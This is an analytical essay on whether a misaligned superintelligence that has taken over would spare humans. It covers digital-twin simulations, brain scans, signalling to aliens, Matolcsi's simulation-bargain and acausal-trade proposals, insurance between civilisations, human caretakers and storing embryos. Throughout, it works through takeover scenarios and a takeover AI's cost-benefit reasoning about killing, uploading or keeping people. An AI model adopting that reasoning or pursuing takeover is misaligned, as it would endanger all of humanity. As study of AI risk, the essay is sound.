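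Imitating whole populations already requires few resources, though. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews. In a test on 400 results from opinion surveys, about 6 percent of its simulated answers would have had to change for the totals to match the real ones. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about equally well. However, the 400 results came from families of surveys used to train the system, and the larger models were more accurate on new questions.

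### Scanning brains instead

Arbital's archive would contain brains, which hold much more than anyone could say in an interview. Nobody can make such an archive yet. In 2024 researchers published a map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. The same year, another team published a scan of one cubic millimetre of human brain containing about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The scan took up 1,400 terabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times as large as the sample. At that resolution, the raw images of one person's brain would fill about 1.7 billion terabytes, more than five million times as much as two-hour interviews with everyone on Earth.

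An AI could compress the images, but it would need more than a map of the connections to reproduce a working brain. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but it hasn't been enough on its own to predict everything the worm does. It doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change how the neurons behave. To make an upload, a running emulation of a particular person's brain, an AI would need to know all this for some 86 billion neurons.

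A superintelligence might still be able to build such an archive, but it would have to develop the technology first, and living people would be useful for that. Preserving brains might be much easier than reading them, so the AI could also store the tissue and scan it later. The AI would only need to learn the same things from an upload as from the living person, so whether the upload counts as a surviving person is a separate question.

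### Checking the copy against the original

The strongest reason to keep living people is that an AI with only simulations can't always tell a discovery about people from a mistake in the simulation. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,058 Americans, who had each answered more than 500 questions, with their AI twins in 12 psychology experiments. In one, on whether the wording of a choice affects what people choose, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in the twins. In another, on whether people stick with something because they have already paid for it, the effects were −0.62 and +0.91. The researchers could tell that the twins were roughly right in the first experiment and had the direction wrong in the second only because they had the human results.

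They also worked out how many human answers the twins could save. Let ρ be the correlation between twins and people after subtracting the average for each experimental group. It measures whether a twin can predict who will answer higher or lower than the rest of their group. At best, predictions from the twins reduce the number of human answers needed for a given precision to

(1 − ρ²) × the original number

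The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, and even in that experiment the researchers would still have needed about 93 percent of the people. The median was 0.028. These digital twins ran on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, but newer models gave similar results. In a further study of how American Democrats and Republicans see each other, the best average correlation was 0.22.

By this measure, almost nothing could fully replace people. Halving the number of human answers needed would require a ρ of about 0.71. In Park and colleagues' study, people's own answers two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.76 on questions with ordered answers. If the same figure applied here, twins that predicted people's answers as well as their own earlier answers did would still leave 42 percent of the human sample necessary.

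But an AI would need that kind of precision only if it had to know exactly what living people think. Governments and companies need to know this because people vote and buy things. If there were no people, there would be no public opinion to get wrong, and the 46 percent approval rating wouldn't matter. Much of the value of knowing about people comes from having to deal with them, so that part of the value isn't an independent reason to keep them. People would still be useful as evidence about other minds, but for that an AI would mostly need its simulations to get the general patterns right.

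Answers from a few real people can help correct many errors in those patterns. In the study of Democrats and Republicans, GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were off by an average of 47 points. When Wang and colleagues corrected them using some of the real participants' answers, the error fell to 15 points with 25 people and 3.5 points with 500. This worked for five of the six models, but the error for the sixth, Llama 4 Scout, stayed near 30 points however many people they used.

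The AI could also prepare tests in advance by recording how people behave and withholding some of the records from the simulation, much as Park and colleagues did. But these tests would cover only the questions the AI had thought to ask while people were alive, so it would want new people to test the simulation on a new kind of question.

### How many people, and for how long?

The number of people needed for such checks depends little on the world's population. In a random sample of n people, the margin of error for a yes-or-no question is at most about 98/√n percentage points. A thousand people give a margin of 3 points, 10,000 give 1 point, and a million give a tenth of a point. Increasing the sample from a billion people to eight billion reduces the margin by about two thousandths of a point.

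An AI interested in human variety would want more than one sample. Up to a thousand speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would be at most 7 million people. The AI might also want to study whole societies, since studying individuals separately wouldn't show how markets or religions work. A hundred societies of 100,000 people would be 10 million. Either project would use about a tenth of a percent of the present population. Only an AI that wanted to watch a full-sized civilisation, or the actual future of this one, would have a scientific reason to keep everybody.

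How those people lived would depend on what the AI was studying. Participants in the 2012 discussion noted that a scientific motive doesn't protect anyone's quality of life, and that faithful re-creations of history would include its poverty and early deaths. An AI that wanted to observe natural behaviour would have a reason not to keep people in tanks, and might leave them in ordinary towns and hide that they were being studied. But it could also start a famine to study the effects.

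The AI would need living people less as its predictions improved. Once it could predict the behaviour of newly born people about as well as their own past behaviour could, it would learn little from observing more. Reaching that point might take decades or far longer. A few million people use so few resources that even a small chance of learning something more could justify keeping them alive.

A superintelligence could instead store frozen embryos and raise new people whenever a question came up, which would take fewer resources than keeping a population alive. This might work almost as well for questions about the human body. It would work less well for questions about language, family life or politics, because only machines would raise the children.

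## Could sparing people win something from other powerful parties?

An AI that wanted to study people could use recordings or raise new people later. But if a rival AI or an alien civilisation cared what happened to the people alive at the takeover, and rewarded the AI for leaving them alone, neither substitute would earn the reward. Outside observers are therefore the most likely source of a good that has no substitute, which is the L in the decision rule.

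Observers might treat people's survival as evidence of how the AI would treat them, or they might simply want people to survive and offer the AI something in return. If they only need evidence, the AI may find another way to provide it, but observers who insist on living people won't accept a substitute.

### What would people's survival tell an observer?

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an act that takes money or effort can convey information even when it is otherwise useless. Employers can't see directly which applicants will be good at a job. If good workers find it easier to get a degree, getting one may be worthwhile for them but not for bad workers. Employers can then learn something about an applicant from the degree, even if the course taught nothing relevant.

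Suppose that aliens want to trade with an AI that is *reliable*, meaning that it keeps agreements even when it could gain by breaking them. They want to avoid an *opportunistic* AI, which would cheat. Let R be the value to either AI of being trusted, and let c₁ and c₂ be what the reliable and the opportunistic AI would lose by sparing people. Only the reliable AI spares people if

c₁ < R < c₂

If the reward is R = 5, and a reliable AI gives up c₁ = 2 by sparing people while an opportunistic one gives up c₂ = 8, the reliable AI has a net gain of 3 and the opportunistic one would have a net loss of 3. Aliens who find living people can therefore infer that the AI is reliable. If both AIs would give up only 2, both spare people, so the aliens can't learn which kind of AI they have found and have no reason to offer the reward.

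There is no obvious reason why a reliable AI and an unreliable one would lose different amounts by sparing people. A reliable AI would lose less if it were fond of people, but the substitution objection is about an AI that is indifferent to them. For example, a paperclip maximiser that keeps its promises gives up as many paperclips by leaving the Earth alone as one that breaks them.

Patience is a more promising difference. Sparing people means giving up resources now, and the AI may not meet anyone for millions of years, so an AI that cared mostly about the near future would not find the reward worth waiting for. Aliens would also have good reason to prefer a patient partner, because an impatient one would care less about being caught cheating later. But an AI could show patience in other ways, such as leaving a nearby star untouched for a million years.

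The signal is weaker still because almost any AI that had taken over, even an opportunistic one, could easily do without one planet. But killing people might still count against it. Suppose half of all AIs are reliable, and 99 percent of the reliable ones and 90 percent of the opportunistic ones spare their makers. An observer who starts out 50 percent confident that an AI is reliable should raise that to about 52 percent if it finds the makers alive, and lower it to about 9 percent if it finds them dead. Sparing people would therefore earn the AI almost no extra trust, but avoiding the loss of trust might be worth giving up one planet.

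This only works if most AIs spare their makers. If only 2 percent of reliable AIs and 1 percent of opportunistic ones did so, an AI that had killed everyone would be typical, and finding its makers dead would leave the estimated chance that it is reliable at just under 50 percent.

Another superintelligence might be able to inspect the AI's code, or demand a deposit that the AI would lose by cheating. Either would reveal more about how the AI treats an equal than its treatment of people does. A deposit wouldn't show how the AI behaves when it thinks nobody can punish it. But sparing people wouldn't show that either if the AI did it to impress observers, because it would be acting as though it was being watched.

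### Rival AIs and aliens

If several AIs shared power after a takeover, each could watch how the others treated people, but would probably care more about how they treated AIs. An AI that broke every promise to people would still be a good partner to other AIs if it kept every promise to them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word to people, because they couldn't punish it. Rival AIs could punish it, but they would need their own reason to do so.

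Aliens would be even less able to check what happened. David Matolcsi, whose proposal is discussed below, thinks the nearest aliens expanding through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, because they would already have conquered the Earth if they were more common. An AI would therefore have tens of millions of years to prepare for a meeting. It could kill everyone, keep records, and later build people who sincerely remembered a peaceful takeover. If aliens couldn't distinguish these people from real survivors, they would have little reason to be impressed by either group.

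Aliens might also want to buy people. Soares thinks this is more likely than most other ways humanity might continue after a takeover. However, he expects the AI to sell stored brain scans, which it could keep for millions of years without feeding anyone. Kind aliens might give the people in the scans a place to live, but Soares thinks they would be a small minority of the bidders. He thinks anyone who woke up after such a sale should expect something weird rather than nice.

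Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that buyers of scans don't have to outbid each other, because the AI needs almost no resources to copy a scan. A sale to unpleasant aliens would not stop kind ones from buying a copy too. This improves the chance that some copy of a person ends up somewhere good, but it doesn't help the copies that end up elsewhere.

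If the buyers are happy with scans, the AI can collect the full price without leaving anyone alive. Even buyers who wanted living bodies might accept ones the AI had grown just before delivery. Only a buyer who objected to the original deaths would give the AI a reason to prevent them.

### An AI that can't be sure it has won

People who had survived elsewhere would be such buyers. Christiano's idea that they could simulate victorious AIs and reward the kind ones goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson posted a version on a message board called SL4. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses it briefly under the name "anthropic capture". The most detailed version is Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), which works as follows:

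1. Somewhere, a civilisation like ours succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its values, and spreads across a large part of the universe.
2. It uses a little of its wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations only have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world. If computers can't do this well enough, the civilisation can use real planets with fake stars.
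3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to prevent the building of other dangerous AIs, leave people alone, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. If it does this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.
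5. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of the simulations, so it has a reason to behave in the same way.

The AI has to change its code before it becomes clever enough to test whether it is in a simulation. Otherwise it could spare people until it established that its world was real, and then kill them. Matolcsi expects an AI in the real world to grow more confident that it isn't in a simulation as it spreads through space, since simulating so much space would take enormous resources. But by then the change to its code would prevent it from harming people.

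His offer also distinguishes between living people and copies. He would pay ten planets for leaving people alone, with a deduction for each person killed during the takeover. He would pay two if only some people survived but were free. He would also pay only two if the AI killed everyone's bodies but ran their uploads in a virtual world, as long as the uploads had experiences like the originals'. He would pay up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that people there didn't object to.

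Suppose the AI gives up one planet if it leaves people alone, and a hundredth of a planet (an invented figure) if it scans and runs everyone instead. If the AI is in a simulation, it loses nothing real by sparing people, because the simulated planet is no use to it. The table shows its expected gain in planets, compared with killing everyone, for different probabilities that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations.

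| Chance of being in such a simulation | Kill everyone | Keep uploads | Leave people alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.09 | −0.45 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 4.50 |

Leaving people alive is better for the AI than killing them if the chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. But the AI could also upload everyone, and leaving them alive is better than that only if the chance is above about 11 percent. Below roughly half a percent, the AI should kill everyone without uploading them. If Matolcsi rewarded the AI as much for uploading people as for leaving them alive, it would never have a reason to leave anyone's body alive.

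The ten planets are only an illustration. Sparing people might also delay the AI's expansion into space, and the AI could lose far more than one planet as a result. Matolcsi says the simulators should then raise their offer to make up for that loss.

A reader replied that an AI that had won could run simulations too, and reward young AIs for ignoring people. If AIs win much more often than people do, they could run far more of these simulations. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with the rewards. He would give up ten distant planets to save one inhabited Earth, because he cares about the people on it. An AI that just wants as many planets as possible would never give up more than one planet to gain one, so it has no reason to offer more than he would.

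### Somebody has to pay

In a 2022 post, Soares rejected hopes of this kind. He argued that an AI might well be good at cooperating with agents it can't communicate with, but would do so only when this got it more of what it wanted. It would not give people a few stars out of a general spirit of cooperation. Someone would therefore have to give the AI something it values more than what it loses by sparing them. People couldn't do this by asking for half the universe and promising to return a little of it, because the AI would be better off keeping the half.

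Soares also asked why anyone running a simulation would reward kindness to humans in particular, when they might just as well reward the AI for being good at pursuing its own goals, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a species like ours are the most obvious candidates to run such simulations, because they have a reason to be interested in the moment when AI takes over from its makers. He wrote his post mainly so that an AI could read it and see that some people did intend to run them.

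He accepts that the proposal is a form of *acausal trade*, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other will do. The people who survive in one world reward an AI there because this makes it worthwhile for an AI in another world to spare people. No message or planet passes between the worlds, and each side acts on a prediction that the other would do its part.

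Seen in this way, the number of simulations doesn't matter, at least to an AI that adds up its paperclips across all worlds. A million simulations paying ten planets each are worth the same to it as one paying ten million. What matters is how much the survivors pay in total, compared with what the AIs that win have to give up. Suppose that people keep control in a share p of the worlds like ours, and that sparing them elsewhere costs each AI one planet. The survivors in each successful world then have to pay more than

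(1 − p)/p planets

If people succeed in a fifth of these worlds, the figure is 4 planets. If they succeed in 1 percent, it is 99, and if they succeed in one world in a billion, it is about a billion. Because a billion planets would still be a tiny part of the universe, Matolcsi thinks humanity could make the trade even with poor odds.

Soares thinks the odds may be much worse than this. Somebody might give humanity a 20 percent chance of success because they don't know how difficult aligning AI is, but this doesn't mean that people succeed in 20 percent of worlds. If the problem is far too difficult for a civilisation like ours, people may fail in practically all of them, and this is exactly the case where people here would need somebody elsewhere to rescue them.

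Soares puts this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits into branches where chance events turn out differently. If only one branch in 2⁷⁵ (about one in 38 billion trillion) succeeded, its survivors could not buy a single star for the people in the other branches, even if they spent everything they had. He suspects that people about to die from an AI have even fewer close counterparts who survive.

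Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied by applying this to Soares's own career. Whether he was born depended on tiny chance events a few decades ago. So if his work reduces the risk of a takeover by even one in ten billion, chance events over that period must make at least that much difference to the outcome, which is vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. Matolcsi added that if Soares's work has a smaller effect than that, he would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

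Soares agreed that 75 coin flips' worth of luck could well be enough if it came fifty years earlier, when it could change who was born. He was much less sure about the last few years before a takeover. This concession supports Matolcsi's argument but isn't enough to establish it. As Greenblatt pointed out, success in only one world in ten billion would still make the trade difficult, and people whose history split from ours decades ago may care less about us than about counterparts closer to themselves.

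Those people would also have other uses for their resources. They might have enormous numbers of doomed populations to choose from. They might decide that the same planets would do more good as homes for new people, or they could recreate the victims in their own simulations without giving the AI anything. Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to agree. Many people today would gladly give up a few distant planets to save an inhabited Earth, and they could give those planets from their own share.

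It is less clear whether they would still want to. One reader compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's promise to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour such a promise if it concerned only a hundred-millionth of his money, but he weakened his own promise. He now says that if humanity wins, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it, unless a serious objection turns up that nobody has thought of yet.

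### Could doomed civilisations insure each other?

Payment could also come from aliens who faced the same danger and survived. In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt imagines three inhabited planets, each with a 50 percent chance of losing control to an AI. Each species would give a thousandth of its future wealth to avoid dying. They agree that any species that keeps control will pay the AIs on the other planets to spare their makers. If the three outcomes are independent, each species' chance of survival rises from 50 percent to 87.5 percent, because everyone survives unless all three lose control.

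Real civilisations could not meet to sign such an agreement. Greenblatt suggests that those that succeed would still give what it required, because they would have wanted the agreement before they knew how things would turn out, and because they expect others in their position to reason the same way.

Soares objects that failures are likely to be correlated. If aligning AI is too difficult for species at about our level, all three planets fail and the agreement saves nobody. He also doubts that competent species would join, just as people wouldn't share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. They might give him money, but as charity rather than insurance. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he started smoking, and so would everyone else who didn't yet know whether they would smoke. To Soares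 this sounds like a contract that becomes void if anyone thinks about it too hard, since a competent species could work out that it was competent before agreeing to anything.

Soares's reply is a good reason to expect a small pool, but it doesn't show that nobody would contribute, and sparing people takes so little that a small pool might be enough. Greenblatt supposes, conservatively in his view, that species which evolved and kept control of their future hold 1 percent of all resources and would use a millionth of their share to save others, which is a hundred-millionth of all resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably use less than a billionth of what the AI eventually controls, so even this low estimate of the contribution is ten times what the AI would need.

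Christiano and Shulman had made the same general point in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*. One of Christiano's weak reasons is *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL). This is the idea that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents far away will choose, so the agent should give some weight to their goals if it wants them to give weight to its own. Christiano thinks this might make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares replied that ECL had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he tried to examine it closely.

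Neither side has any measurements. The 1 percent and the millionth are guesses about civilisations that nobody has observed, and their product, a hundred-millionth, could easily be a thousand times too high or too low. A reader of Redwood Research's notes agreed with much of Greenblatt's reasoning but gave only about a 1 percent chance that an AI would spare people because of humans in other branches, and a 5 to 10 percent chance that it would do so because of aliens.

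### Would the payers accept copies?

Even a generous reward from other parties would keep people physically alive only if those parties specifically wanted that. Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone as uploads might use only about a trillionth of the AI's resources, a thousandth of his upper estimate for keeping them physically alive, so an AI offered the same reward for either would choose uploads.

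The AI's choice therefore depends on how much more the payers would give for living people than for uploads. Take Greenblatt's figures of a hundred-millionth for the whole payment and a billionth for the cost of keeping people alive. Suppose all the payers wanted people to survive in some form, but those insisting on living bodies held only a twentieth of the money. The AI would earn an extra half of a billionth by leaving people alive, but doing so would cost it nearly a billionth more than keeping uploads. It would therefore keep uploads, even though the total payment was ten times the cost of keeping people alive. For the AI to leave people alive at these figures, payers holding about a tenth of the money would have to insist on it.

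Payers have some reason to insist that people be kept alive rather than painlessly killed and uploaded, because many people would regard that as death. Matolcsi's prices reflect what he calls the conservative, common-sense part of his morality. Greenblatt counts uploading as survival only if the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection. Survivors who remembered their own fear of dying might well see it the same way, but aliens might not. The reader of Greenblatt's notes thought that general kindness would not be enough, because a kind alien could pay for a trillion happy beings somewhere else. The alien would have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular, in a way that nothing else could make up for.

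The number of people who survive also depends on what the other parties want. When people are useful as a source of knowledge, an AI can keep a sample and lose almost nothing. Matolcsi's offer, by contrast, falls from ten planets towards two as the AI kills more people, so an AI that expected this offer would gain something extra for almost everyone it spared. If the other parties only wanted humanity to continue, the AI could keep a few thousand people on a reserve and take the rest of the Earth.

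Soares thinks the arrangement can be simplified. While he and Matolcsi were negotiating the terms of a bet about it, he withdrew one of his objections, that survivors couldn't tell which AIs to simulate or what those AIs wanted. He accepted that survivors could look for young species nearby that were about to lose control to an AI. But then, he argued, they wouldn't need to hide. They could introduce themselves to the AI and buy its makers, instead of secretly watching it and rewarding it with two stars for giving up one. He concluded that Matolcsi's scheme amounts to a sale to local aliens, which he had thought possible all along.

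Matolcsi still sees a use for the hidden version, because it could influence an AI that had no aliens within reach. A hidden observer who rewards the AI only for living people also gives it a reason to spare them. Aliens who arrive after the takeover and are willing to buy scans don't, because the AI can kill everyone first and lose nothing.

### Would an AI reason like this?

These arguments can influence an AI only if it finds them convincing. Some agents would respond to a simulation but not to acausal trade. *Causal decision theory*, a standard account of rational choice, tells an agent to consider only what its action would cause. An AI that followed it would have no reason to spare people for a reward in another universe, because sparing them wouldn't cause the reward. But if it thought it might be in a simulation, it would have a reason to spare them, because doing so might cause the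 simulators to reward it. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over could plausibly reason this way, so he would actually run many simulations, even though a different kind of AI would respond to predictions alone.

But other parties could exploit the same AI. If an AI will give things up whenever enough simulated copies of it would be rewarded for doing so, anyone with a large computer can make it an offer. Greenblatt expects that rivals would take everything such an AI had, and people would then have to bargain with the rivals. Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants might be the first simulators the AI thinks of, so it could commit to sparing people before making any worse deals.

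Soares raises a different problem for an AI that cares mainly about its own experiences. If people create thousands of copies of it and treat them badly whenever it disobeys, they are threatening it. He expects a sensible AI to ignore threats, because giving in to them invites more. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten an AI, and says he isn't doing so. His simulators would reward the AIs that cooperate and give the others a comfortable retirement on a computer, so each AI would be glad to have existed. This is a fair answer if the AI wants paperclips and the offer is extra planets, but it is less convincing for an AI that wants only to survive, because Matolcsi also suggests giving such an AI at most a 25 percent chance of survival if it harms people unnecessarily.

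The AI might also consider so many possible simulators that they cancel out. One reader asked why people don't treat crows better, in case the descendants of some cleverer crows are running a simulation to see how humans behave. Matolcsi answered that no crow has ever worried about losing a war with primates and wished for such a simulation, while many people today are worried about AI. But the crow argument hasn't changed how anyone treats crows, and an AI could understand the case for sparing people just as well and still not be moved by it.

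Matolcsi takes seriously the possibility that an AI would refuse to give up a nice, tangible planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. He guesses that an AI with that attitude would struggle to take over the world, but he admits that some people are very shrewd about politics and would never act on an argument about simulations.

There may also be no acceptable way to reward the AI. If it wanted to use its ten planets for something monstrous, the simulators would refuse to hand them over, and an AI that expected this might see no point in cooperating. Even an AI that accepted the whole argument could kill a great many people on the way to power. Matolcsi would deduct planets for each death, but an AI racing against rivals would be competing for the whole universe. He thinks that it would not attack Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that his offer would not stop it from destroying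 the United States if doing so helped it win.

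## Would an AI keep people as insurance?

An AI that expected no reward from aliens or simulators might still keep people in case it needed them later. A disaster might destroy its machines but leave people alive to rebuild them. The AI might also have overlooked some use for people, and it couldn't undo their extinction.

### Who would restart the machines?

Marginally Clever's *Why Artificial Intelligence Won’t Kill Everyone* gives a simple version of the disaster argument. A massive solar flare burns out the circuits of AIs living in the asteroid belt and shuts them all down, and humans then turn them back on. As it stands, this isn't very convincing, because switching a machine on doesn't repair a burnt-out circuit, and people would have to reach the asteroid belt without working machines.

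*Living with AGI* (2025), by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, makes a more careful case that people would survive as caretakers, ready to repair the AI's equipment after a solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a system-wide failure. People heal from injuries and can improvise when something unexpected happens. Most importantly, a disaster that disables electronics may leave human brains unharmed.

A backup that fails for different reasons from the main system can be very valuable. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a disaster will disable all the AI's machines, and a 1 in 10 chance that people would then manage to restore the AI. In that case, keeping people would be worth one ten-thousandth of everything the AI hoped to achieve. That is far more than Greenblatt's upper estimate for keeping people alive, which is a billionth of the AI's resources.

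But the AI could also bury spare machines. If one set had a 99 percent chance of surviving the disaster and restarting everything, people would matter only if that set failed too, so their value would fall a hundredfold, to one millionth. Three more such sets would reduce it to one trillionth, too little to justify the resources needed to keep people alive.

This calculation assumes that the sets fail independently. Four vaults that run the same faulty software could all fail on the same day. The AI could reduce this risk by using different hardware and software in each vault and scattering the vaults across the solar system. It could even grow biological caretakers of its own design if it wanted brains that a solar flare couldn't damage. But one mind would have designed all of these backups, and it might have made the same mistake in each. The best reason to keep people as a backup is probably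 that the AI did not design them.

People would also have to restore the right AI. Vinge suggested that people would eventually build superintelligence again, but a paperclip maximiser gains nothing if the new superintelligence has a different goal. The maximiser would have to leave people a copy of itself and rely on them to run it. A. Nobody proposes making people depend on the AI for comfort and security, so that they repair it for their own sake.

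Even so, A. Nobody doesn't think an AI would need human caretakers, who would be an extra layer on top of its own backups, and considers it possible but unlikely that an AI would keep them. A commenter thought even this was a surprisingly inefficient choice for a superintelligence.

### Letters to a future AI

The argument from ignorance appears mostly in letters people have written to future AIs. In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Alexey Turchin collects around 40 reasons for an AI to spare humanity, whatever its goal. He hopes an AI will read them while it is smarter than people but not yet a superintelligence, and could still overlook something. He thinks such a message has about a 1 percent chance of working.

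Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) wrote a shorter letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, that draws on Turchin's. They invited readers to share copies so that it might influence the training data of future AIs. Chakrabarti (2025) revised their letter to cover the whole biosphere as well as people. His version asks the AI only to delay replacing humanity, perhaps for hundreds of years.

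The argument about ignorance is simpler than the letters' many arguments about simulations and aliens. An AI may not be able to bring people back after killing them, but it can spare them now and still kill them later. Turchin therefore advises the AI to postpone anything irreversible until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe.

Turchin uses the same point to answer a standard objection to arguments from remote possibilities, which is that the possibilities cancel out. If there is a tiny chance that people will be extremely useful, there may be an equally tiny chance that they will do great harm. He replies that the two cases aren't symmetrical, because an AI that waits can respond to whichever possibility turns out to be real. This is a good reply as long as waiting uses few resources and people don't do the harm before the AI can respond.

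Miller and colleagues also suggest that the AI might be wrong about its own goals, because its training might have given it aims it doesn't fully understand. It should therefore be extremely confident that it understands itself before it kills anyone. Turchin adds that its makers know what they meant it to do, and it couldn't ask them once they were dead. But an AI that wants paperclips doesn't necessarily care whether its makers meant it to want them. The argument works for an AI trying to follow its makers' intentions, but even that AI might find the answer in a record of what they wanted.

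One commenter thought the letter was pointless because a superintelligence would already know every argument in it. If so, such letters may not matter much, but the AI would still have to decide whether the argument about waiting was correct.

### What is it worth to wait?

Economists worked out how to value this kind of caution while studying nature conservation. The main early papers were Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and one by Claude Henry from the same year. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on environmental policy, explains the idea with a forest its owner could turn into farmland. The owner knows what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Waiting lets the owner find out before deciding whether to clear the forest, which can't be undone.

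An AI could reason about people in the same way. Suppose that converting the Earth would give it 10 units of whatever it wants in this period and 10 in the next. Suppose also that people have a 5 percent chance of being worth 300 units in the next period and a 95 percent chance of being worth nothing. The AI will know which by the time that period begins.

| What the AI decides now | This period | Next period, on average | Total |
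|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the Earth | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep people permanently | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait, then choose | 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

If the AI thought it had to choose between converting the Earth now and keeping people permanently, it would convert the Earth. Waiting is better than either, because the AI can keep people if they are useful and convert the Earth if they aren't. Its advantage over converting now is

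p × (G − D) − C

Here p is the chance that people are useful, G is what they would be worth if they are, D is what the AI would get in the next period by converting the Earth instead, and C is what it gives up by waiting. With these numbers, the result is 0.05 × 290 − 10 = 4.5 units. If the chance were 3 percent, the result would be −1.3 and the AI would convert the Earth at once.

Miller and colleagues tell the AI that preserving its options should have a high expected value, because it will learn much more than it knows now. But a valuable option may still be worth less than what the AI gives up to keep it. Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the chance to learn before deciding can never have a negative value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. In the 3 percent case, that chance is worth 8.7 units, because an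 AI that left people alone in this period would expect 18.7 units if it could learn and 10 if it couldn't. It would still do better by converting the Earth immediately and getting 20.

Waiting also helps only if the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime, as the OECD chapter points out. In the example, the AI will most likely learn that people are useless, so 95 percent of the time it waits one period and then converts the Earth. A commenter under the letter, writing as the AI, made this point: "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". That AI would keep people in some form until it had worked out its best strategy, and after that only if they were part of it.

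Turchin expects people to remain worth keeping, because an AI that has spread through half the galaxy has little use for one more planet. In the formula, C and D shrink relative to everything else the AI has. But p would probably shrink too as the AI learned more, and people's survival would depend on whether p fell faster than C and D. Turchin claims that people's value will always be high enough to justify keeping them, and thinks it is "safe to say" that they are worth at least 1 percent of all the AI's resources, but he doesn't derive that figure from anything.

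He also suggests that an AI might use more computing power to work out whether people were useful than it could gain from their atoms. In that case, it would do better to leave people alone and reconsider once it had a galaxy's worth of computers.

Evidence from conservation suggests that option value can matter without being decisive. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified protecting more of them. But accounting for that uncertainty mattered much less than correctly estimating the forests' ordinary benefits, such as those to the rest of the world. Similarly, an AI deciding whether to keep people might learn more from a good estimate of what they can do than from a theory of how long to wait.

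### Could the AI keep the option without the people?

The argument so far assumes that the AI must either keep people alive or let them go extinct permanently. It could instead store what it would need to make people again. Turchin, who wants to save everyone, gives figures that show how much less this would take than keeping people alive.

| What the AI keeps | Turchin's estimate of the mass |
|---|---|
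| The whole Earth | 6 × 10²¹ tons |
| Everyone, on a space station | about 10¹¹ tons |
| A small group, on a space station | a few thousand tons or less |
| Information about humans | several milligrams |

A space station for everyone would have a mass of 10 tons per person, a fifth of the per-person figure Turchin assumes for the International Space Station. It would use less than a hundred-billionth of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system. Because saving everyone would take so little material, even a remote chance that people were useful might justify it.

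But the AI would compare each option with the next one down in resource use. Suppose that having people available later is worth a billionth of its resources, that records alone preserve 90 percent of this value, and that records and a small group together preserve 99 percent. These percentages are invented to show how little the other eight billion people might add. Saving them would be worth a hundred-billionth of the AI's resources (1 percent of a billionth), about what their station would use. Leaving them on Earth would tie up 60 billion times as much matter. Turchin still recommends sparing the planet, because asteroids may be easier to mine and the Earth may be unusual enough to be worth studying.

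Miller and colleagues anticipate the idea of storage and ask the AI whether it is sure that preserving humanity would take more resources than eliminating it and bringing it back. A critic of their letter objected that they gave no figures and that supporting eight billion people takes a lot of resources. Their comparison also leaves out the chance that the AI will ever need people. It has to support living people either way, but it only has to bring people back if it needs them. If that chance is 1 percent, bringing people back could take almost 100 times as many resources as preserving them and still be the better choice.

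Turchin himself suggests a version of this as a last resort. If the AI has to kill people, he asks it to wait as long as it can and to kill them reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them. The request is sensible for someone about to die, but it also gives an indifferent AI a way to keep much of the option without keeping anyone alive.

DNA would be the easiest thing to store. A human genome has about three billion letters and fits in less than a gigabyte, so the genomes of eight billion people would fit in about six billion gigabytes. Compression could shrink this enormously, because people's genomes are nearly identical. Frozen embryos are bulkier but closer to being people, and they can last for decades. In 2025 a woman in Ohio had a baby from an embryo stored since 1994. Without living women, the AI would need an artificial womb that could support a whole pregnancy.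 Nobody has built one yet, but the AI could keep a few people alive until it had one.

### What would storage miss?

Neither genomes nor embryos contain a language, a religion or the knack of repairing an old engine. The AI could record all of these, but it would have to choose what to record before it knew what people might be useful for. Living people have an advantage here because they preserve many things that nobody thought to write down.

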